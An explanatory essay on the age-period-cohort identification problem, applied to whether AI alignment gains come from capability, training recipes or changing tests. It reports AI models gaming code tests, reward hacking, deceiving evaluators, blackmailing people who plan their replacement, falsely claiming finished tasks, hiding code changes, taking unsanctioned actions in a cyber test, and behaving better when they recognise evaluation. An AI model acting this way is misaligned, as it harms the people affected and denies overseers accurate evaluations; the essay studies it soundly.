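# The age-period-cohort identification problem and trends across AI model releases

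## Age, period and cohort, and the AI release trends that resemble them

Age-period-cohort analysis studies how an outcome, such as a death rate or a vocabulary score, changes with three kinds of time. Age is the time since a person's birth, period is the date of observation, and cohort is the person's date of birth. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019), a review of the field, links each to a different kind of cause. People change as they grow older. Events such as a war or a new drug affect everyone alive at the time. People born at different times also carry different upbringings through life, so a population changes as the old die and the young replace them. Because age equals period minus cohort, any two of the three determine the third, and the data alone cannot fully separate their effects, which demographers call the identification problem.

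People who compare successive AI models face a similar problem. Newer models have tended to do better on tests of behaviour, but they are also more capable, and their developers used newer training methods.

### Frost's tuberculosis table

The standard first example is tuberculosis. *The Age Selection of Mortality From Tuberculosis in Successive Decades* (Frost, 1939) followed the disease through fifty years of Massachusetts death records. Wade Hampton Frost, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, died before the paper came out, and it was found in his desk drawer, according to *Cohort analysis* (Comstock, 2001). Frost noticed that the adult death rate from tuberculosis peaked at ages 20 to 29 in 1880 but at ages 50 to 59 by 1930. For some years he believed this meant that the disease no longer killed many vigorous young adults and had become a danger of middle age and later, when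 resistance declines.

Then he laid the same numbers out differently. Here is part of his table for men, in deaths per 100,000:

| Age | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | **288** | 207 | 149 | 81 |
| 30–39 | | **253** | 164 | 115 |
| 40–49 | | | **175** | 118 |
| 50–59 | | | | **127** |

A grid like this, with ages in rows and periods in columns, is a Lexis table, after the demographer Wilhelm Lexis. Each cohort moves one row down and one column to the right every decade, so its history lies on a diagonal. The bold figures belong to men born between 1871 and 1880. (The empty cells would hold men born earlier.)

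In the 1930 column, the death rate rises with age, from 81 to 127. Along the bold diagonal it falls with age, from 288 to 127, and it also falls along the next two diagonals. So the men in their fifties, who had the highest rate in 1930, had faced much higher death rates when they were young. Frost concluded that the late peak was a residue of higher rates earlier in life, and he wrote to a colleague that the first arrangement had obscured this.

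As the men on a diagonal grow older, the decades also pass, so the fall could come from aging or from the passage of time, and cohort need not be the explanation. Comstock later interpreted the fall as the result of a shrinking risk of infection over time combined with a steady pattern of vulnerability with age. Fosse and Winship add that later cohorts may have been healthier to begin with, and that new treatments and diagnostic tools, and changes in how doctors classify a disease, all arrive on particular dates.

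Frost's figures contain an example of the last of these. For 1880 to 1900 he could get comparable figures only for tuberculosis of the lungs, so he multiplied them by a factor to estimate deaths from all forms. From 1910 he had counts of all forms. Some of the difference between the 1900 and 1910 columns may therefore come from this change in method, which a reader couldn't detect from the table alone.

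Fosse and Winship describe age, period and cohort as observed stand-ins for causes that usually go unmeasured, since dates themselves cause nothing. This distinction matters most for extrapolation. The Norwegian physician K. F. Andvord had already noticed the regular shape of the cohort curves and proposed using it to forecast deaths at ages the cohorts had not yet reached. Frost found the idea "tempting and encouraging but perhaps dangerous".

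### The trend across AI releases

AI developers generally use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks alignment improved quickly during 2025. His evidence in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*, comes mainly from automated auditing. An auditing agent, itself a language model, receives a scenario, such as one in which the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web or faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people. The agent acts out the scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the exchange. Leike calls this metric very imperfect but the best available for alignment.

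On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, was a lot more aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released on 22 May. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, did even better. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equal to Opus 4.5.

The trend covers only six months and starts at a low point. Leike was growing nervous earlier in 2025 because the first models to undergo heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were showing worrying habits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the test cases meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations. Early snapshots of Opus 4 set records for deception, though Anthropic removed most of it before release. These models were among the most capable at the time, so a trend line drawn in spring 2025 might have sloped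 the other way.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, made a general version of the optimistic claim in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026). He wrote that as models become more capable they also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour. He calls the graphs "fake" because he drew them from intuition. He also thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and he lists dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attack and reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole instead of doing the task) as unsolved. Barak can claim that capability and alignment have risen together without claiming that one causes the other. Since he describes his own research as an attempt to make the alignment line steeper, he presumably doesn't think greater capability will improve alignment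 enough by itself.

In 2026 the pattern first held and then became less tidy. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of its tests, with its major models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview in April fitted Barak's claim perfectly. Anthropic described it as its most capable model to date, and *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, quotes the company calling it the best-aligned as well, "by a significant margin". (The company also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, since a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.)

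Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic rated its behaviour roughly level with the earlier Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and reported that it was its most aligned model yet on the audit, ahead of Mythos 5. But Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored slightly worse than Opus 5.

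Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 shows what goes into such a score. The audit consists of about 4,100 sessions for each model, built from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and the judge scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to believe people who claimed an authorisation it could not check. It also ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. These differences are not visible in the overall score. By that score, the most capable model was no longer the best aligned, which is some evidence against the view that alignment simply follows from capability, though the gap is small and the comparison involves only one pair of models.

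The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports gains in coding, reasoning and vision. An outside group tested Fable 5.2 on its own benchmark of situations that tempt a model to cheat. The group's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published under the pseudonym peralice (2026), reports that the model cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. On that evidence, the trend had resumed.

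Yet in September Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these cards as they appear, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that "low" was still right.

### Three readings of the same trend

An alignment score is any measured rate or rating of how well a model behaves, with higher meaning better. Anthropic's audit reports misbehaviour, so its numbers must be reversed. Capability is a model's general ability, as summarised by an index over many benchmarks. The release date is the day a model became available to users. The recipe vintage is the date when the developer settled the model's data mix and training procedure. Like a birth year, it is a proxy, in this case for the recipe itself.

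**Capability brings alignment.** A model that understands its instructions better will misread fewer of them, and a model that can finish a task has less reason to falsely report finishing it. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, provides some support for this. It reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often left large tasks unfinished and said they were done. But this happened mostly on work near the limit of the models' ability, and in many cases the author could not tell whether the cause was poor alignment or limited ability.

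If that is right, a fixed set of tests will make each new model look better than it is. As ability grows, the old scenarios become easier, and scores go up even if the model is just as inclined as its predecessors to bluff when a task is too hard. Testing whether that inclination has changed would require giving each model tasks that are hard *for it*. The capability reading also has to explain early 2025, when stronger models behaved worse.

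**Newer training recipes improve alignment.** This is Leike's own explanation, and he credits simple, specific interventions. To deal with agentic misalignment, in which models acting on their own do things like blackmail people who plan to replace them, his colleagues made some supervised training examples, some prompts for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Leike also remarks that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. He offers no experiment, but if he is right, alignment depends on the training recipe and greater capability does not guarantee it.

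Training recipes can also make a model's behavior worse. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords at login screens, and that the habit carried over to exercises without that flaw. About half of the computer-use exercises either rewarded hacks or made them possible. Anthropic has withdrawn those from future runs until it can fix them. The next models will also be newer and more capable, so if they guess fewer passwords, anyone who plots the scores against release date or capability would wrongly attribute the improvement to that variable instead of the change in exercises.

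**The measurement has changed, or developers have trained against it.** Readers who replied to Barak pressed this objection hardest. They argued that tests measure detected misalignment, not actual misalignment. Developers work on whatever the tests detect until it no longer shows up, so models would look better over time whether or not actual misalignment had fallen. Barak answered that the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited, and that people notice the improvement in ordinary use as well as in evaluations. One critic replied that ordinary use can miss the same problems that evaluations miss.

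The simplest version of this explanation, that the tests got easier or merely different, can't account for the whole trend. Anthropic ran one classifier over the training of every Claude model released since Opus 4.6, looking for episodes in which the model lied about its own work. Across each model's full training, the rate fell from about 0.45 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.20 per cent for Fable 5, but the exercises differed from model to model, and Anthropic warned that this might explain some of the fall. On exercises that the models shared, the rate still fell, from 0.59 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

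Training against the test is harder to rule out. Anthropic says that, unless marked otherwise, its alignment evaluations use none of the prompts or detailed scenario designs that it uses in training. That helps, but Leike also says the audit has been useful for guiding the company's alignment work, and a developer who keeps whichever fixes raise the score is fitting to the test even if no test item enters the training data. According to the Redwood essay, this kind of overfitting is part of why the models behaved worse in use than Anthropic's system cards had led the essay's author to expect. Anthropic's researchers found a related pattern in the summer of 2026. The company had made substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but in new simulated settings they found agents altering records and hiding code changes. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's own tests, caught the recent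 cybersecurity incidents.

Another possibility is that models behave better when they recognise a test. When peralice added one line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, its cheating rate in one environment dropped from 34 per cent to 7. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), collects Anthropic's figures on how often a model's internal activity tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This happened in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Evidence against this possibility comes from 2025, when Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious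 of tests and the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike took this to mean that awareness plays a minor part. That evidence is a year and several models old, and peralice's result makes it risky to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

In a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), recreated the test in simulation and found similar results in models from several developers, with the problems most pronounced in Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew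 they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The disagreement matters because future models may not all come from the same developer by gradual steps. Suppose another company releases a model far more capable than any today, trained by its own recipe. If capability brings alignment, the model should score well and behave well. If alignment depends on the training recipe, Claude's record is weak evidence about the new model, and one would want to know what went into its training. If the scores mostly reflect measurement, the model may do very well on every audit its developer knows about and still do almost anything in a situation nobody thought to test. Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he expects many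 current methods to work differently once they can't.

Each reading is probably partly true. But the release record is a poor source for estimating how much of the improvement each one explains, because capability, recipes and tests have all been changing together.

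## What an exact linear dependence leaves undetermined, and what it does not

For people, the dependence among age, period and cohort is exact, so algebra can show which questions no amount of data can answer. The data leave only one important number undetermined, but that number enters the slopes of all three effects, and researchers usually want to know those slopes.

### The number that data cannot fix

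Suppose that age, period and cohort each have a steady effect on some outcome Y, such as a score on a vocabulary test. The simplest model adds the three effects together:

Y = μ + αA + πP + γC + error

Here A is a person's age, P the year of the test, C the year of birth and μ a constant. The slopes α, π and γ are the changes in the score for each one-year increase in A, P and C, respectively. The model is additive, so each effect has the same size whatever the values of the other two variables.

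Now take any number v. Add it to α, subtract it from π and add it to γ. The predicted score changes by

vA − vP + vC = v(A − P + C)

and because age equals period minus cohort, the bracket is zero for everyone. For a person born in 1980 and tested at 40 in 2020, it is 40 − 2020 + 1980. So the new slopes predict exactly the same score for every person in every year, whether v is 1, −7 or a million.

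A larger sample can't determine the three slopes, because every choice of v gives the same average score in each cell of a Lexis table. It only makes those averages more precise. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, a recent guide for psychologists, notes that the problem remains even if researchers observe the whole population. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, distinguish sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, from a lack of identification, which means that even unlimited data would not determine the quantity.

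Different values of v can describe worlds that produce the same data but need quite different explanations. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, imagines a world in which age, period and cohort each raise a health score by 1 point a year. Setting v to −1 turns it into a world in which period raises the score by 2 points a year and age and cohort have no effect.

### What the data do fix

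Period equals age plus cohort, so one can replace P in the model with A + C and collect the terms:

Y = μ + (α + π)A + (γ + π)C + error

Age and cohort can vary separately, so an ordinary regression can estimate both of these sums, usually called θ1 = α + π and θ2 = γ + π. Adding v to both α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves θ1 and θ2 unchanged. Because both sums are identified, so is their difference, θ1 − θ2 = α − γ.

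Each of these quantities corresponds to a direction in the Lexis table. A cohort moves down a diagonal, growing older as the calendar advances, so its score changes by θ1 a year. Along a row, age is fixed while the year of observation and the year of birth both advance, so the score changes by θ2 a year. Down a column, the year of observation is fixed and each step to an older age is also a step to an earlier birth year, so the score changes by α − γ per year of age.

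In Frost's tuberculosis table, the death rate per 100,000 fell between 1900 and 1930 by 161 among men born in the 1870s and by 207 among men aged 20 to 29. Within 1930, it was 46 higher among men in their fifties than among men in their twenties. The fall of 161 equals the fall of 207 offset by the rise of 46, and any two of these changes always determine the third in this way. They therefore provide only two independent facts about the three unknown slopes for age, period and cohort.

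This is why neither common study design isolates the effect of age. A single survey compares people of different ages who also have different birth years. A study that follows one cohort compares the same people at different ages, but also in different years. As Fosse and Winship point out in their review, the survey estimates α − γ and the follow-up study estimates α + π, and researchers tend to call both results the effect of age.

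The difference between age groups in one survey period and the change within one cohort as it ages can even have opposite signs. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, analysed answers from 41,126 Americans, collected between 1972 and 2018, to the question of whether most people can be trusted. For the surveys of 2005 to 2009, he estimates from his model that the trusting share was 22 per cent among people aged 18 to 22 and 36 per cent among those aged 83 and over. Among people born between 1912 and 1916, however, the share fell from 49 per cent at about 60 to 39 per cent in their eighties. Trust rises with age in the first comparison and falls in the second, but neither measures the effect of aging itself.

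Repeating the survey for many years supplies both θ1 and θ2 but still doesn't separate the slopes. *Age-period cohort models* (Fannon and Nielsen, 2018) gives the example of savings. In a 2018 survey, older adults might have more savings because people save more as they age or because later cohorts are less careful with money. Ten more years of surveys add the possibility that the cost of living has been reducing everyone's savings.

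### Three accounts with one fit

Suppose a researcher finds θ1 = 3 and θ2 = −2 for the vocabulary score. As a cohort ages, its score rises by 3 points a year, and at any given age the score falls by 2 points from each birth year to the next. All the following slopes agree with that:

| Age slope α | Period slope π | Cohort slope γ | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −5 | People learn nothing by growing older. The times improve everyone's vocabulary, but each cohort starts well below the last. |
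| 3 | 0 | −2 | People learn as they grow older. The times make no difference, and each cohort starts a little below the last. |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | People learn quickly as they grow older. The times erode everyone's vocabulary, and all cohorts start level. |

All three rows of the table predict the same change between, for example, a person aged 40 in 2020 and a person aged 41 in 2022, who was born a year later. Age rises by 1, period by 2 and cohort by 1, so the top row gives 0 + 6 − 5 = 1, the middle row 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 and the bottom row 5 − 4 + 0 = 1.

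They all fit the data equally well, but the choice among them has practical consequences. If each cohort starts with a smaller vocabulary than the last, a government might look at its primary schools, but school reform would not address the cause if current conditions are shrinking the vocabulary of people of all ages.

There are infinitely many other solutions. Since α = 3 − π and γ = −2 − π, a researcher who knew the period slope could calculate the other two. Fosse and Winship describe this geometrically. Before any data are seen, the three slopes could be any point in a three-dimensional space. Setting θ1 to 3 confines them to one plane, and setting θ2 to −2 confines them to another. The two planes meet in the solution line, which contains every combination that fits. Many estimators that report a single answer work by selecting a point on this line. Weaker assumptions can narrow the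 solutions to part of the line.

Even without such assumptions, the line does not pass through every combination of signs:

| Period slope | Age slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Negative | Negative |
| Between 0 and 3 | Positive | Negative |
| Between −2 and 0 | Positive | Negative |
| Below −2 | Positive | Positive |

The data alone rule out four of the eight possible combinations of signs. The age and period slopes add up to 3, so they can't both be negative, and the period and cohort slopes add up to −2, so they can't both be positive. The three slopes therefore can't all be negative, and they can't all be positive, which would mean that people learn with age, conditions improve over time and each generation is better than the last.

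How much this helps depends on the application. Two patterns remain possible whatever θ1 and θ2 are. In one, the age and cohort trends go up while the period trend goes down, and in the other all three directions are reversed. A large enough v in one direction or the other produces each pattern. Some of the remaining combinations will have implausibly steep slopes, but judging them implausible requires outside knowledge.

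Researchers often choose a point on the line unintentionally when they leave out one of the three variables. Leaving out period gives slopes of 3 for age and −2 for cohort, the middle row of the first table. Leaving out age gives the top row, and leaving out cohort gives the bottom row. Each regression runs without error and gives precise estimates. But as Fannon and Nielsen explain, leaving out period does not remove its slope. The coefficient on age becomes α + π, so it still includes any steady period effect.

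### Gelman's party-identification example

An opinion poll found that Americans in their mid-forties were the most Republican age group in 2006. Gelman (2008), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, suspected a cohort effect, with many of these people keeping the party they had chosen when they came of political age under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. But the poll would look the same if people generally moved towards the Republicans in middle age and away again later.

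He proposed checking older polls. If the most Republican group in 2002 was four years younger than in 2006, the same birth cohort was the most Republican in both years, which would favour his explanation. If the most Republican group was the same age in both years, age would be the better explanation. He had planned to have someone do the analysis, but no one did, and he cited this to illustrate how much work such studies take.

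He used an imaginary country to show that even a perfect series of polls would leave something undetermined. Since 1948, everyone there has become 1 percentage point more likely each year to be a Democrat. Each year of age makes a person 1 point more likely to be a Republican, and each cohort is 1 point more Republican than the one born a year earlier. In terms of the Democratic share, the slopes for age, period and cohort are −1, 1 and −1, so θ1 and θ2 are both zero. The polls would show the same Democratic share at every age, in every year and for every cohort, just as they would if all three slopes were zero.

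Gelman asked what it would mean to speak of a trend towards the Democrats that each new cohort exactly cancels, and he didn't conclude that the two descriptions are equally believable. Fannon and Nielsen report that the sociologists Voas and Chaves argued similarly about religion in Britain. When Voas and Chaves plotted religious affiliation over time, each cohort's line was roughly flat and lay below the line of the cohort before it. Either affiliation depends on cohort alone, or the effects of aging and of the times happen to balance. They chose the cohort explanation because they thought such a balance implausible.

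This is good reasoning, but it relies on a judgement about coincidences that isn't in the data, and it works best when the sum is close to zero. Two effects that add up to exactly 0 look suspicious, but a sum of 3 doesn't, since any two effects have to add up to something. The same reasoning would therefore give little guidance for the vocabulary score.

### Bends are easier than slopes

Real effects are rarely linear, so the usual model gives every age, period and cohort its own coefficient. The biostatistician Theodore Holford showed in 1983 how to split each set of coefficients into a straight line and the departures from it. Changing v changes the slopes of the lines but not the departures, so the departures, or curvature, are identified.

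Here is how the data reveal them. Take people born in 2001 as they go from 17 to 18, and people born in 2002 as they go from 16 to 17 over the same twelve months. Each group is compared only with itself, so cohort effects drop out. Both groups live through the same year, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the period effect. The remainder is

(α₁₈ − α₁₇) − (α₁₇ − α₁₆)

where α₁₈ is the effect of being 18. This shows how much more the step from 17 to 18 matters than the step before it. Adding v to every year of aging would lengthen both steps equally and leave the difference as it was. The same trick works for period and cohort.

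A table with ten ages and ten periods contains nineteen cohorts, so with the constant the model has 40 coefficients. By Fannon and Nielsen's formula, the data fix 36 combinations of them, which leaves four numbers undetermined. Three of these only set the zero points of the age, period and cohort scales, which analysts can do by convention. The fourth is v. The statistician Stephen Fienberg therefore called the identification problem "a linear effects problem" in *Some Personal History With APC Analysis*, and held that no technical method could solve it. Removing the constraint requires specifying something that nobody can test.

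Many useful questions are about bends in a trend. Fannon and Nielsen describe a study in which the economist McKenzie examined how Mexico's 1995 peso crisis affected household consumption. He compared the change from 1994 to 1996 with the changes over the two years before and the two years after. A steady trend of any size cancels out of that comparison. Gelman's check on older polls works for the same reason, because a hump that moves with a cohort is a bend, not a slope. The effects of sudden events are especially easy to detect. Bell mentions mortality research that found the two world wars in the period effects and the 1919 influenza pandemic in the cohort effects.

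Gradual bends are harder to interpret. Suppose the departures from a straight line at five successive ages are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. If the age slope is zero, the outcome is lowest in the middle. If the slope is 4, the same departures give −6, −5, −2, 3 and 10, and the outcome rises at every step. The same bend is a midlife slump in the first case and accelerating growth in the second. In Bell's study of mental health in Britain, a U-shaped course over adult life became a more continuous decline once he assumed a flat trend.

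So the age at which an effect peaks is not identified, even though a peak seems to depend only on curvature. Frost asked at what age tuberculosis is most dangerous, which is a question about such a peak.

Testing whether period matters can also mislead. A researcher may set all ten period coefficients to zero and find that the model fits just as well. Only eight of those restrictions can affect the fit, because the other two set the period effect's zero point and slope, which the data leave undetermined. The test therefore shows that the period effect has no bends, but the effect could still be a steep straight line.

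### Forecasts

A forecast is a prediction for a cell that nobody has observed yet, and predictions don't depend on v. In the vocabulary example, where θ1 = 3 and θ2 = −2, suppose we want to forecast how much a cohort's score will change over the next ten years. Its members will be ten years older and the calendar will have advanced ten years, but their birth years will be the same. Age, period and cohort slopes of 0, 3 and −5 give a rise of 0 + 30, slopes of 3, 0 and −2 give 30 + 0, and slopes of 5, −2 and 0 give 50 − 20. The forecast is a rise of 30 in all three cases, so anyone willing to extend the straight lines can ignore the identification problem.

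This stops being true when the forecaster treats one of the effects differently from the others. Period effects are usually the hardest to forecast, because the data may already include the ages and cohorts of interest but never include future years. A cautious forecaster might hold the period effect at its latest value. The same three sets of slopes, which fit the past equally well, then give forecasts of 0, 30 and 50.

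Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen, in *Forecasting with the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, worked out which methods of forecasting the period effect are safe. If an analyst adds an arbitrary slope to the past period effects, the forecast must continue that added slope so that the other effects can cancel it. Extending a fitted straight line meets this condition. So does a random walk with drift, which continues the average past change from the latest value. Forecasting the past average fails, as does a random walk without drift, which repeats the latest value. In general, a safe rule starts from the latest value, continues the latest change, and makes any further adjustment using only the curvature of the past effects.

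The unsafe methods make a different assumption at each point on the solution line, even though they appear to assume only that nothing more will happen. Freezing the period effect cancels an improvement if the true period slope is 3, but a decline if it is −2.

A government may ask what will happen to vocabulary if whatever has been changing from year to year stops. This is a causal question, and its answer could be 0, 30, 50 or any other number. The straight-line forecast is identified without separating the effects only because it assumes that every cause will continue at its present pace, so it may still be wrong.

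### What an effect of a date would be

So far "effect" has meant a coefficient. What it would mean for a date to affect a person is less clear. An experiment changes one factor and holds the others constant, but nobody can change a person's age while holding both the year and the birth year constant. Some critics have concluded that the three cannot each have a causal effect. Bell disagrees, writing that the experiment would require a time machine or a technology for aging people, which makes the effects hard to find but does not show that they don't exist.

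The dates only stand in for other causes, as the sociologist Clifford Clogg argued in 1982. In a passage that Fosse and Winship quote in their review, he called them "merely indicators of other variables" and the model an accounting scheme. On this view, there is no need for the impossible experiment of changing a birth year by itself. It makes sense to ask what schools, vaccines and diets do, because people can change those.

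On Clogg's view the question is meaningful, but the analyst can't answer it while the causes are unmeasured, because only the dates are available to represent them and every point on the solution line fits the data equally well. Measuring the causes is one remedy, but it can still be unclear whether an effect belongs to period or cohort. Bell points out that a medical advance may help people of all ages at once, which is a period effect, or help only those who were young when it arrived and stay healthier for life, which is a cohort effect. It may well do both, so an analyst who knew that medicine was responsible still wouldn't know which slope to attribute the change to.

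In *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, Luo and Hodges (2019) doubt that independent, additive cohort effects exist. They build on the demographer Norman Ryder's 1965 argument that social change sets cohorts apart only if it affects people of different ages differently. They therefore define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, the extent to which a period's effect depends on a person's age.

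The algebra partly supports them. If cohort has a curved effect that includes a C² term, that term expands to (P − A)² = P² − 2AP + A². The middle term is a product of age and period, so the supposedly additive model already contains an interaction.

Luo and Hodges propose fitting age and period first and then examining what remains along each cohort's diagonal. In a table of five ages and five periods, the longest diagonal has five cells. The additive model gives all five the same cohort effect, which implies that whatever affected those people in youth has affected them equally strongly ever since. Luo and Hodges let the effect differ across the five cells to test whether an early advantage grows, fades or persists. Their model needs no extra constraint to produce estimates.

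They are surely right that constant cohort effects are an assumption, and often a doubtful one. But the algebra doesn't single out cohort as the effect to define as an interaction, since they concede that one can write any of the three effects as an interaction of the other two. Their reasons for choosing cohort come from Ryder's theory.

The definition leaves out steady trends across cohorts. Suppose that primary schools improve by the same amount every year and that the benefit lasts for life. This fits Ryder's description, since the change reaches only children and stays with them. Among adults, each cohort then scores higher than the last by a fixed amount γ, which gives a linear trend γC = γP − γA. This expression contains no product of age and period, so the interaction model would assign the whole improvement to age and period and find no cohort effect, even though only the schooling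 of successive cohorts changed.

Luo and Hodges could reply, without contradiction, that they never meant to recover a linear cohort trend. But then they are answering a different question, and their model doesn't help determine whether a steady decline in vocabulary comes from new people or from changes in the same people.

One can also accept their point about interactions without giving up the additive terms. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, add terms for individual cells to the usual model, so that cohorts need not follow parallel paths. They summarise the linear part by θ1 and θ2, which they call life cycle change and social change, and don't try to split either. This is closer to what Ryder wanted. In 1979 he called the separate contributions of age, period and cohort "a question without an answer" and advised his colleagues to stop spending time on it.

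## Which dependences among AI models are exact and which are only close

Every person's age, birth year and date of observation satisfy the age-period-cohort equation, and some relations among AI models are just as exact. The relation between capability and release date, which causes most of the problems in practice, is only a strong correlation, and a developer can create an exception by releasing a weak model.

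### Why the literal translation fails

If release date takes the place of period and recipe vintage takes the place of cohort, then age corresponds to release date minus recipe vintage. This difference is development time, the months a developer spends training, testing and preparing a model after settling its recipe. Capability can't take the place of age, even though it seems the obvious choice, because delaying a release from March to June doesn't by itself make a model more capable.

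So a model's capability can't be calculated from the two dates the way a person's age can be calculated from their date of birth and the current date. On 18 September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes. The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The six models range from 87 to 119 on that index, even though they have the same release date and presumably much the same recipe.

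Release date, vintage and development time form an exact triple, since any two of them determine the third. A researcher who suspected that longer testing before release improves behaviour could not separate that effect from steady effects of the two dates. Few people could attempt the analysis, because developers seldom publish the date when they settled a recipe. Most analysts use the release date as the vintage too, which assumes that development always takes about the same time.

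### Test date, release date and time since release

One relation has exactly the form of the original problem. By definition,

test date = release date + time since release

so test date corresponds to period, release date to cohort and time since release to age. All three could matter to an alignment score. Evaluators replace their judge models and rewrite their scenarios as the calendar advances. Release date stands for whatever differs between the models themselves. After release, attackers learn ways round a model's safeguards, and the developer may change the instructions and filters that surround it. If all three effects are steady, the data can't separate their slopes, just as with people.

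The usual test designs make age, period and cohort effects even harder to separate. If a developer tests each model only once, at release, the test date is always the release date. Suppose the judge becomes 1 point stricter each year while the models improve by 3 points. Scores rise by 2 points a year, just as they would if the judge had stayed the same and the models had improved by 2. An outside group that tests twenty models in one week has the same problem as a demographer with a single survey. The older models have also had longer to attract attackers, so the group can't separate the effect of release date from the effect of time since release.

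AI researchers have one advantage here, because they can retest a model years later with its weights unchanged, while a person tested at forty will have aged by the next test.

### Effective compute

Another relation is exact by definition. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

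Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the gain in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as its size and its training text grow. They added a time term to the equation, so that each parameter and each word of text counted for a fixed percentage more each year. They estimated that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

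Between 2014 and 2023, by their reckoning, physical compute grew about a millionfold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. In powers of ten, the multiplication becomes a sum: 6 + 4.3 = 10.3. In general,

E = C + gV

where E is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, C is the logarithm of physical compute, V is the recipe vintage in years from some starting date, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency in powers of ten. A doubling every 8.4 months makes g about 0.43.

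Now suppose an analyst uses E as the measure of capability and wants to know what drives an alignment score S:

S = μ + βE·E + βC·C + βV·V + error

The coefficient βE is the effect of capability, and βV is the effect of a newer recipe apart from the capability it brings, for example through better examples of good behaviour in the training data. βC is any effect of physical compute apart from capability. Replacing E with C + gV gives

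S = μ + (βE + βC)C + (gβE + βV)V + error

The data identify the two sums in brackets if compute and vintage vary separately, but they cannot identify the three coefficients. Adding any number v to βE while subtracting v from βC and gv from βV changes the predicted score by v(E − C − gV), which is zero for every model. Apart from the weight g, this is the same as the age-period-cohort problem.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

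Let g be 0.5 a year, and suppose that a regression on compute and vintage puts the two sums at 0.2 and 1.0. At a fixed vintage, a tenfold increase in physical compute goes with a rise of 0.2 in the alignment score. At fixed compute, each year of vintage goes with a rise of 1.0. These are three of the solutions:

| Capability βE | Physical compute βC | Recipe βV | What would be happening |
|---|---|---|---|
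| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Newer recipes improve behaviour directly. Capability does nothing. |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | Compute works only by raising capability, and newer recipes do most of the rest. |
| 2 | −1.8 | 0 | Capability improves behaviour a great deal. Newer recipes help only by raising capability, and physical compute does harm of its own. |

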